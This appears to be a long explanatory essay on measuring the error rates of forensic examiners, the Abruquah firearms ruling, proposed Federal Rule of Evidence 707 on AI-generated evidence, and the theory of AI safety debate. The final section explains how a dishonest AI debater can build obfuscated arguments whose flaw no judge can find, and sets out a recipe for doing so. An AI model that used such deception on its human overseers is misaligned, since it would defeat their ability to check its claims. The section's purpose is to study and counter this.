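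In the leading fingerprint study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The nonmatching pairs came from searches of an FBI database of more than 58 million people. Such searches return the prints most easily confused with the one from the crime scene. Examiners made 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of true matches. Eighty-five percent of examiners made at least one false exclusion, though 65 percent said they were unaware of ever having made one since training.

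*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and the FBI's newer, larger database, which can return even closer lookalikes. False matches made up 0.2 percent of answers on nonmatching pairs, and false exclusions made up 4.2 percent of answers on matching pairs. One participant made most of the false matches, so the 0.2 percent average may be of little use to a jury in judging the particular examiner who testifies.

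In 2014, the Energy Department's Ames Laboratory ran the only firearms study that PCAST approved of. It later ran another, whose accuracy results appear in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) used guns that had circulated among the public. All three studies had an open-set design.

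| Study | Examiners | Comparisons of samples from different guns | False matches | Inconclusive | Same-gun samples wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames Laboratory (2014), cartridge cases | 218 | 2,180 | 1.0% | 34% | 0.4% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 173 | 2,842 | 0.7% | 65% | 2.9% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 173 | 2,835 | 0.9% | 51% | 1.8% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 228 | 900 | 0.6% | 36% | 0.1% |

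False matches were rare in every study. But when bullets came from different guns, examiners in the second Ames study failed to say so about two-thirds of the time. Most of those answers were "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about how to count them.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Suppose examiners make 1,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns, with these invented results:

| Answer | Number |
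|---|---|
| Match (false) | 10 |
| Exclusion (correct) | 490 |
| Inconclusive | 500 |

If inconclusive answers count as acceptable, the error rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1 percent. If researchers leave them out, it is 10 out of 500, or 2 percent. If inconclusive answers count as errors, it is 510 out of 1,000, or 51 percent. The same three methods give 0.7, 2 and 66 percent for the real bullet results from the second Ames study.

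One argument for accepting inconclusive answers is that bullets deform and fingerprints smudge, so sometimes nobody can tell whether two samples share a source, and an examiner forced to choose would make more mistakes. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory to defend inconclusive answers in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*. An inconclusive answer also makes no claim about the source, so it is hard to call it false.

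Critics reply that the researchers chose the samples, and every pair had a right answer. The examiners also knew that "inconclusive" would not count against them, so they could protect their scores by choosing it for hard comparisons. *How to make better forensic decisions* similarly argues that the option removes from the data the comparisons examiners are most likely to get wrong.

Two critics, Dror and Scurich, proposed that a panel of experts, or the consensus of examiners in the study, should decide when "inconclusive" is justified. If the panel thought the marks were clear enough for an answer, "inconclusive" would count as an error. Guyll and colleagues object that the panel could be wrong too. It could even declare a pair undecidable and count an examiner's correct exclusion as an error.

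How to count errors is also disputed for handwriting comparison. In a study of 86 examiners, 114 of 3,713 judgments (3.1 percent) on samples by different writers were false matches. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, would leave out inconclusive answers, which raises the rate to 3.6 percent. He also objects that the study did not count wrong "probably" answers as errors. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answer that they had also reported the rate he prefers, and that examiners use "probably" deliberately to express weaker support.

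Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, show why a single error rate cannot adequately describe a method's performance. A method that always returns "inconclusive" never makes a false match or a false exclusion, but it is useless. They recommend publishing how often examiners gave each answer, separately for same-source and different-source samples.

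A juror who has heard an examiner declare a match can use such a table directly. In the second Ames study, examiners declared a match for 76.6 percent of bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.7 percent of pairs from different guns, so they were about 109 times as likely to declare a match when the gun was the same. Inconclusive answers belong in the total for this comparison, so the lowest of the three error rates is the right one.

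But that holds only if examiners are as cautious in real cases as in the study. In the invented example, suppose that examiners who know the police have a suspect call 50 of the 500 inconclusive comparisons matches. False matches would then rise from 10 to 60, or 6 percent. Fader found no evidence in the Maryland case that examiners answer "inconclusive" as often in their ordinary work as in open-set studies.

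An inconclusive answer can also help a defendant. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners gave one for 36 percent of pairs from different guns and 6.5 percent of pairs from the same gun. On their figures, an inconclusive answer raises the odds that the guns were different more than fivefold. They therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defense.

### Tests and casework

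Monson and colleagues argue that error rates in practice are probably lower than the rates they measured, because they made the test harder than usual. They chose guns made one after another, which leave similar marks, and steel-jacketed bullets, which take marks poorly. They also told participants not to use their laboratories' usual checks, such as review by a second examiner.

This is open to doubt because the participants were volunteers who knew they were being tested, and 173 of the 256 examiners who first expressed interest took part. Crime-scene bullets may also be in worse condition than test bullets. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, report that no earlier study had measured accuracy on damaged bullets. Their study did so with 49 examiners and 3,156 comparisons.

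Review by a second examiner may catch fewer errors than it appears to. Hamby testified in the Maryland case that in nearly fifty years he had never known the second examiner to disagree with the first. He took this as a good sign, but the second examiner usually knows the first one's answer. In the second Ames study, where examiners worked separately, two of them gave the same answer for nonmatching bullets only 31 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement was between three grades of "inconclusive", but merging neighboring categories raised agreement to only 49 percent. Blind review could still be valuable, because no two examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study made the same false match, so an independent second opinion would probably have exposed all six false matches.

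Accuracy also depends on the gun. Examiners correctly matched 89.7 percent of same-gun bullet pairs fired from Berettas but only 56.6 percent of those from Rugers. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticizes researchers for presenting the results of such studies as the error rate of a whole discipline.

### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012 someone shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera five times in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Abruquah told the police he kept two guns in the basement ceiling, and one was a Taurus revolver. Scott McVeigh, a county firearms examiner, testified that the revolver had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene. No other direct evidence tied the gun to the killing, although a jailhouse informant said Abruquah had confessed. A jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

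Maryland adopted the Daubert standard in 2020, while his case was on appeal. The trial judge reconsidered McVeigh's testimony under that standard, praised the defense for a "Herculean effort" to discredit it, and admitted it again. In 2023 the state's highest court reversed by four votes to three and ordered a new trial. Fader wrote that the studies supported testimony that marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun fired it. Drawing on *Joiner*, he described an analytical gap between the studies and the unqualified statement.

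Fader did not choose one way of counting inconclusive answers. He pointed out that examiners rarely give them in closed-set studies, which suggests that these answers depend on more than the marks. If the inconclusive answers closest to a match counted as false matches, the false-match rate for bullets in the second Ames study would rise from 0.7 to about 10 percent. The trial judge had little evidence about how accurate examiners are with Taurus revolvers. McVeigh did not know how many similar revolvers had reached the area. To his knowledge, nobody in his laboratory had ever failed a proficiency test.

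The dissenters' best argument is that the trial judge deserved deference, having heard the witnesses and weighed every factor. But the general accuracy of firearms examiners, like the effect of PCBs in *Joiner*, does not vary from court to court.

The burden of proof was on the state, but the defense did much of the work of finding weaknesses in the studies, with help from a former FBI metallurgist and a law school dean that few defendants could match. The FBI and the Energy Department had the resources to measure error rates all along. According to Monson and colleagues, the FBI began its research program in 2006 to strengthen the admissibility of this kind of evidence, and the second Ames study was a response to PCAST's criticism. As long as judges admit a method without a measured error rate, prosecutors have little reason to fund a study that could embarrass their witnesses.

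### Limits on what examiners may say

Fader's compromise had precedents. Most courts accepted firearms testimony with little question before 2008, and in 2007 a federal judge in Georgia let an examiner claim 100 percent certainty. Judges then began to restrict how examiners could word their conclusions. In 2010 Paul Grimm, a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, recommended letting an examiner report a match but not a degree of certainty. By 2018, after the PCAST report, he would let McVeigh say only that the marks were consistent. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a murder case in Washington in which Judge Edelman let an examiner say, at most, that the gun could not be excluded.

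Limiting an examiner's wording still leaves room for useful evidence. If the marks clearly differ, the jury should know, and the defendant will want it to. Calling marks "consistent" avoids overstating the evidence, but jurors also need to know how many other guns would leave consistent marks. The testimony means little if one revolver in three would, but it is nearly an identification if only one in a million would. AFTE rejects the *Abruquah* decision and complains that the court gave only vague guidance on what counts as unqualified testimony.

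### Old rulings and new evidence

Courts still disagree about whether to admit examiners' testimony. In *State v. Adams*, Egan (2025) reversed convictions in Oregon because the state had not shown that the AFTE method was scientifically valid. Later that year, with much the same research available, a federal judge in Florida found that an examiner's testimony about a potential match met the Daubert standard, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025).

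A judge who follows earlier rulings may never look at that research. Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026) summarizes an article by law professor Sara Gordon, who writes that Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparison for nearly a century, largely on examiners' claims that it is reliable. Each admission makes the next easier to justify, even if nobody tested the method in between. In Connecticut, a trial judge refused to hear a murder defendant's challenge to gunshot residue evidence, and the state's supreme court ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science*.

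Courts can abandon an old method. For decades, experts traced bullets by analyzing the composition of their lead, and judges across the country admitted the results. Maryland's highest court rejected the technique in 2006, after scientists had undermined its assumptions.

But a new ruling may come too late for people already convicted. One Maryland man was convicted of second-degree murder before the *Abruquah* decision, on the kind of testimony it disallowed. Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (2026) reports that he did not get a new trial. The appeals court reasoned that his lawyer had known at the time that the admissibility of such testimony was disputed.

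## The attempt to apply the same test to AI output: proposed Rule 707

Software now makes some of the comparisons that forensic examiners make by eye. Police can use a facial recognition program, for example, to identify a person in a video. If an expert witness relies on the program, Rule 702 requires the judge to find it reliable before the jury hears the result. But Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it may not apply when the result comes from an officer who merely ran the program. In 2025 the federal committee on evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

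### The same output with and without an expert

Judges have had little trouble screening AI output when an expert presents it. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, discusses two examples in a memorandum to the committee (2026). In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used a commercial tool that scores the importance of patents. He could not explain how it calculated the scores, and the judge excluded his testimony. In a New York trust dispute, an expert had checked his damages figure with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The court entered its own prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

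When no expert presents the AI output, the judge has fewer grounds for excluding it. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under the authentication rule, one way to authenticate the output of a process is to show that the process "produces an accurate result". But the judge only has to decide whether a jury could reasonably think so, which is a lower standard than Rule 702's.

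Capra's example of the lower standard is *United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 appeal about stolen mail. A customer named Karen suspected that someone was taking her letters. She mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed one to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. Gafford objected that she could not say how an AirTag works, but the court let her testimony stand. Capra thinks this foundation would fail under Rule 702. He may be right, but Karen had at least tested the device on a journey whose destination she knew. One trial is weak evidence that the device is accurate, but explaining its electronics would not have been evidence of accuracy.

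The committee's chair, Furman, gives two reasons for treating AI output like expert testimony. A program's mistakes can lie buried inside it, where they are hard to detect, and nobody can cross-examine a program. For the second reason, the committee doubts that the hearsay rule would help. That rule keeps out many statements made outside court so that the other side can question the speaker in person, and here there is no speaker to call. (Bellin disagrees, and his article proposes a "hearsay solution".)

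However, an opponent can do something similar to cross-examination by running the program again with the same or slightly different input, as the New York court did with Copilot. This requires access to the program, so the committee's draft note tells judges to consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can use the system, for example through a research license.

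### The 2025 draft and the 2026 redraft

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish its draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The two-sentence draft would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a human witness would have to meet them to say the same thing. It would not apply to "simple scientific instruments". The committee's example of evidence the rule would cover was an AI report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

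Public comment ran until February 2026 and included two hearings. Of the 59 written comments that arrived on time, 3 supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft for further discussion.

| | 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
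| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof |
| Test | Rule 702(a)–(d), by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| How to prove reliability | Not specified | Ordinarily through an expert; by other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the opponent | Not in the text | Required |

The narrower wording addresses the most common complaint, that "machine-generated" could cover faxes, emails and the contents of a phone. The earlier draft also exempted simple instruments without defining them, a problem that a witness pointed out in written testimony for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing on Proposed Amendments* (2026). The redraft instead exempts facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

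"Artificial intelligence" is not a precise term either. The redraft borrows a definition from a 2020 statute, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, which arguably includes a thermostat. The other condition, that the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, does the most to narrow the rule. A thermostat's output would not meet that condition if it showed only that a room was cold, since a person doesn't need expertise to say so.

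A different group of critics wanted AI to have its own standards. Written testimony submitted to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges would have to translate the "vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. Capra replied that many programs will reach the jury through an expert, who must satisfy Rule 702 anyway, and that a program should face the same test with or without one. This seems right, because a party could otherwise choose the easier test by deciding whether to hire an expert. The draft note does some of the translating. For instance, Rule 702 requires an expert to have sufficient facts or data, so a judge applying Rule 707 would ask whether the program's training data represented the population in the case.

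### Whether tests can replace an explanation

Commenters also disagreed about whether a program's test results could ever replace an expert who explains it. Capra drafted one version that always required an expert to satisfy the judge, and another that also required the expert to appear before the jury, which would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Committee members preferred his compromise, which ordinarily requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that find a low error rate.

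Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, who also studied removals to federal court, argue for requiring an explanation in a 2024 article that Capra excerpts, because *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method and not only the result. They say the explanation must accurately represent what the system did, make sense to the person hearing it, and contain enough detail to justify the output. They doubt that any expert can explain a neural network this way, since it is a program that learns from examples and even its developers do not fully understand its internal calculations. They therefore think a judge should exclude its output even if it is usually right.

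Two image-recognition programs illustrate the danger. One seemed to recognize horses, but it relied on a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. The other told huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, writing in 2025, would accept good independent tests instead. They borrow a question from a textbook by computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: would you rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but comes with no explanation?

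The horse program is a problem for both sides. An explanation of how it worked would have exposed the copyright tag, if anyone could have produced one. A test on more pictures from the same collection would have missed the tag, because those pictures would have had it too. But a test on pictures from someone's phone would have exposed it, even if the tester didn't know how the program worked. The test needs to resemble the case, and the draft note does include the question of whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances.

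Closed-set studies of firearms examiners were unlike real cases because every bullet had a match. A developer could make the same mistake when testing facial recognition, by searching only for people whose photographs are in the database. In a real case, the police cannot know whether the culprit is in their database. Suppose a program wrongly matches a photograph with one innocent person in a million, and the police search five million faces. On average, five innocent people will match. If the culprit is in the database and also matches, one of the six matches is correct. If he is not in the database, all five matches are wrong. A jury that heard only the one-in-a-million error rate would badly misjudge the evidence.

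Even with these difficulties, testing is a better guide to reliability than explanation. Researchers learned how accurate firearms examiners are by testing them, although nobody could say exactly how they recognize a match. Dennis Carlson, the tire expert in *Kumho Tire*, could explain his method at length, but that did not make it reliable. The draft note gives more weight to explanation. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain, although a proponent may overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by presenting validation studies.

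The note's caution is easier to defend as a response to the shortage of good tests. Feigenson and Carney found little independent evaluation of AI programs used in the justice system, partly because some companies keep their code secret. They knew of no tests of generative AI models that would satisfy *Daubert*. Developers also update their software, so a study of last year's version may reveal little about the version the police used.

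Even with a good test, the jury would still see output that no witness can be questioned about. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. The opponent could also call an expert or point out that the program has contradicted itself, if they can afford the expert and have had access to the program.

### Whether courts need the rule

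The Justice Department told the committee that it preferred to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet become a problem, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing it. She did not object to software that only copies the contents of a phone, but she was concerned about AI tools that then search the copy for patterns or infer who knows whom, which an expert would normally do.

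Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors would have to prove that their software is reliable and defenders would gain a ground for objecting to it. Capra's recent cases do not settle the matter. One involved an AirTag, which is not really the kind of AI that worries the committee. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match, but the ruling concerned whether he could sue over the officers' lack of training, not what a jury could hear. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages supported only by a certificate. Defense experts said that someone had probably used AI to create them. Under the existing rules, the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more proof of their accuracy.

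However, the shortage of clear examples is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A defense lawyer with no rule to invoke may not object, and courts seldom write opinions about evidence admitted without an objection.

Other opponents disagreed about what the rule would do. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that favors free enterprise, liked the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Some commenters worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use experts. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To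 Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Who is right depends on how judges treat AI output now. If most would handle it as the judge in *Gogic* did, Rule 707 would add little, and its exception for unusual cases might let in evidence that they currently keep out. If most would follow *Gafford*, the rule would make them stricter. The redraft reduces the risk of letting in more evidence by normally requiring an expert. The ACTL, an association of trial lawyers, endorsed Rule 707 because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

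### The rule's status in December 2026

The redraft differed so much from the published version that the committee would have had to invite comments again. On May 7, 2026, it decided not to invite them yet. Members agreed unanimously to discuss the redraft in the fall with technology experts and practicing lawyers.

At the same meeting, the committee considered a Federal Judicial Center survey of all federal trial judges. Of the 931 judges who responded (45 percent of those asked), only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. That count has little bearing on Rule 707, which concerns output that everyone knows came from AI. The committee has a separate draft rule for deepfakes, which are fabrications passed off as genuine. Nobody has published a comparable count of how often parties offer acknowledged AI output without an expert, which would help settle the dispute between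 the Justice Department and the defenders.

The committee scheduled its fall meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the defense-side group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the October symposium is meant to find out whether the two AI rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It mentions concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

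Rule 707 has not been adopted in any form. The committee that supervises the drafters next meets on January 5, 2027. Even before the fall meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect, which would mean December 2029 at the earliest. Bellin writes that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

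## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find: the theory of AI debate

Rule 707 was proposed partly because nobody can cross-examine a program. In AI debate, another program cross-examines, and it may be much better at finding mistakes than the human judge. But in experiments with people, researchers found that a debater can build a false argument whose flaw an equally skilled opponent cannot find. Theorists have since designed debate rules under which such an argument gives the debater no advantage, though these rules also reject some honest arguments.

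### Recursive debate

The prime-counting game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei described is an example of recursive debate. The first debater splits a claim into sub-claims that together imply it, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can decide the disputed claim directly. Whoever is right about this last claim wins the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large software change. In a debate about the change, the opponent says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the software runs on a different version of the library. A human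 can quickly check the version without reading the rest of the code.

This can save the judge a lot of work. If every claim splits into 10 sub-claims and there are six levels, the full argument ends in a million small steps, and the judge looks at only one. But the judge learns something about the original claim from that step only if the opponent chose well. When the original claim is false, at least one sub-claim must be false too, and the opponent has to pick a false one at every level. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that a judge with little time could settle extremely complex questions this way, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so would always know which sub-claim to pick.

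### Physics debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on people debating physics problems in front of human judges. The judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument but could not solve the debate problems themselves.

Debaters defending wrong answers found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

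| Trick | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and steering away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the conclusion |
| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
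| Overstating confidence | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

The last change matters because overconfidence usually wins. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 percent looks better than an honest debater in 98 cases out of 100. Under the new scoring, the overconfident debater gains a little in those 98 cases and loses far more in the other two.

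Ambiguity required a more unusual remedy. A dishonest debater can say something vague and decide later what it meant, once it is clear which meaning is convenient. With AI debaters, the organizers can save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and let the opponent question the copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument has come under dispute. If the debater had settled all the details in advance, the opponent can attack the one that is wrong. Otherwise the copy's answers are likely to contradict the debater's, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In court, a lawyer can confront a witness with earlier testimony, but only on questions that somebody thought to ask at the time. A saved copy can answer new ones. (Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered for the human debaters.)

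### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano could not find a rule to stop obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. In their recipe for making one, the debater starts with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true. The debater looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many useful falsehoods that the wrong answer is easy to support.

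They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement with a 50 percent chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. An opponent who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which claim to dispute. The dishonest debater can split each claim again using new statements, which produces four claims, only one of them false. After 13 rounds there are 8,192 claims, and still only one is false.

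Questioning a saved copy of the debater does not help here. It exposes debaters who are hiding something or making up details as they go, but this debater has committed to every detail and does not know where the flaw is either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and finding them was far beyond any computer. A dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors other than itself, picks some number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but knowing which one to dispute, round after round, would amount to finding the factors.

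The example works if both claims cover only possible factors below the number's square root. As it stands, the honest debater could always tell that one of the two claims is false, because a product of two different primes has one factor below its square root and one above it.

The honest debater's argument consists of the quick test and a proof that the test never labels a prime number composite. The dishonest debater can answer that some step of this proof must be mistaken, without saying which, and the two sides then sound much alike. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody finds a mistake, that is some reason to believe the proof, while failing to find factors is very weak evidence that there are none. Barnes and Christiano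 found it much harder to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart in the physics debates, where they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

### Why spot checks fail

If the opponent cannot find the flaw, the judge could check some steps at random. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge has time to check 100. If only one step is false, the judge has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If 1 percent of the steps are false, the judge has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 100 checked steps are true is about 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent.

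| | 1 false step in 10,000 | 100 false steps in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 100 random checks find one | 1% | 63% |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance | 9,500 | about 300 |

An argument is fragile if one or a few false steps can overturn its conclusion, and robust if it would take many. A mathematical proof is usually fragile, while a claim that rests on dozens of separate studies can be robust because a few of them could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Spot checks work for robust arguments because a false conclusion would require many false steps. They also work for short arguments because the judge can check nearly everything. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough or robust enough for random checking. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either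 kind.

A heavy penalty for debaters caught in a lie would not solve this. In principle, a penalty 10,000 times larger makes up for a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting caught. But an AI learns from what happens in its training debates, and it would go through thousands of them, on average, before it was penalized for lying.

### Honest arguments that look the same

Rejecting every long, fragile argument would keep a judge from being fooled, but honest debaters need such arguments too. Barnes and Christiano show partial outlines of honest arguments about the physics problems. With less than half of the argument expanded, an outline already had around 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If each of 30 steps independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 74 percent.

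An expert may have reached the answer quickly, using concepts and instincts built up over years. The judge does not share these, so the expert has to replace each shortcut with a long explanation. The explanation no longer matches how the expert thinks, and the expert may be unable to tell whether it contains a mistake.

Whether an argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge hears one side present a complicated argument and the other side say that it must contain a mistake, without being able to say where. Every step the judge checks turns out to be right if the argument is honest, and almost every step does if it is obfuscated.

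The more likely the opponent was to find a flaw if there was one, the stronger the evidence that the argument is sound when the opponent finds none. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the opponent finds no flaw. If the opponent finds the flaw in 90 percent of flawed arguments, the chance that this one is sound rises to 91 percent (1 / 1.1). If the opponent finds the flaw in only 1 percent of flawed arguments, the chance rises to just 50.3 percent (1 / 1.99), even though the judge hears the same thing in both cases.

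Barnes and Christiano's main point is that an honest debater may be unable to show the judge which of these situations they are in. Perhaps a flaw really would have escaped notice, or perhaps the debater does not know. The debater may also know, but only from having seen many similar problems, and be unable to turn that experience into an argument. The expert witnesses in *Kumho Tire* raised a similar difficulty for courts.

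### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. The first debater writes out the entire argument, down to steps that a human could judge. The opponent points to one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The opponent can go through the steps one at a time and predict what a human would say about each, so it no longer needs to guess which branch contains the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The number of questions for the human judge stays the same however long the argument is. They also extended the result to judges who do not always give the same answer to the same question.

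The drawback is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about this work, points out that an AI may solve a problem quickly using shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, while a version that humans can check may be too long to write. If an AI's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. With recursion, the debaters could write out the AI's 1,000 steps, pick one, and write out the 1,000 steps beneath it, for a total of 2,000, but the opponent must again know which step to pick.

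The post explores a way to keep recursion. When the first debater claims to know the answers to a class of hard questions, the opponent makes up a similar question whose answer it already knows and asks a fresh copy of the first debater. In the RSA example, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask the copy for the factors. This test works only if the copy cannot distinguish the invented question from a real one and the opponent can invent such questions. For some puzzles based on cryptography, making up a puzzle with a known answer is as hard as solving one.

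### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent, called the estimator, has to give reasonable probabilities but doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting reward, which it is more likely to receive the more the estimator agrees with it.
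2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains when it predicted the direction of the change and loses when it got the direction wrong.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. At the last level, a human judge's answer takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

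The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise with each round, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early will lose more than it gained when it finally contradicts itself or the human judge.

Suppose the prover makes an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true but adds that they are not all true, so it can still say that the original claim is false. The prover picks a sub-claim and bets that 90 percent is too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. It could do better only if it knew something about where the flaw is that the estimator did not.

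In ordinary recursive debate, the opponent loses when neither side can find the flaw, but here the prover loses. Similarly, the party offering an expert in court loses the dispute over admissibility when the judge cannot tell whether the expert's method is reliable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided it knows the answers to all its sub-claims and its argument is robust in a sense they define. The second is that for any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 80 percent of the time can earn only about 80 percent of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, so training it for reward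 should push it toward correct answers.

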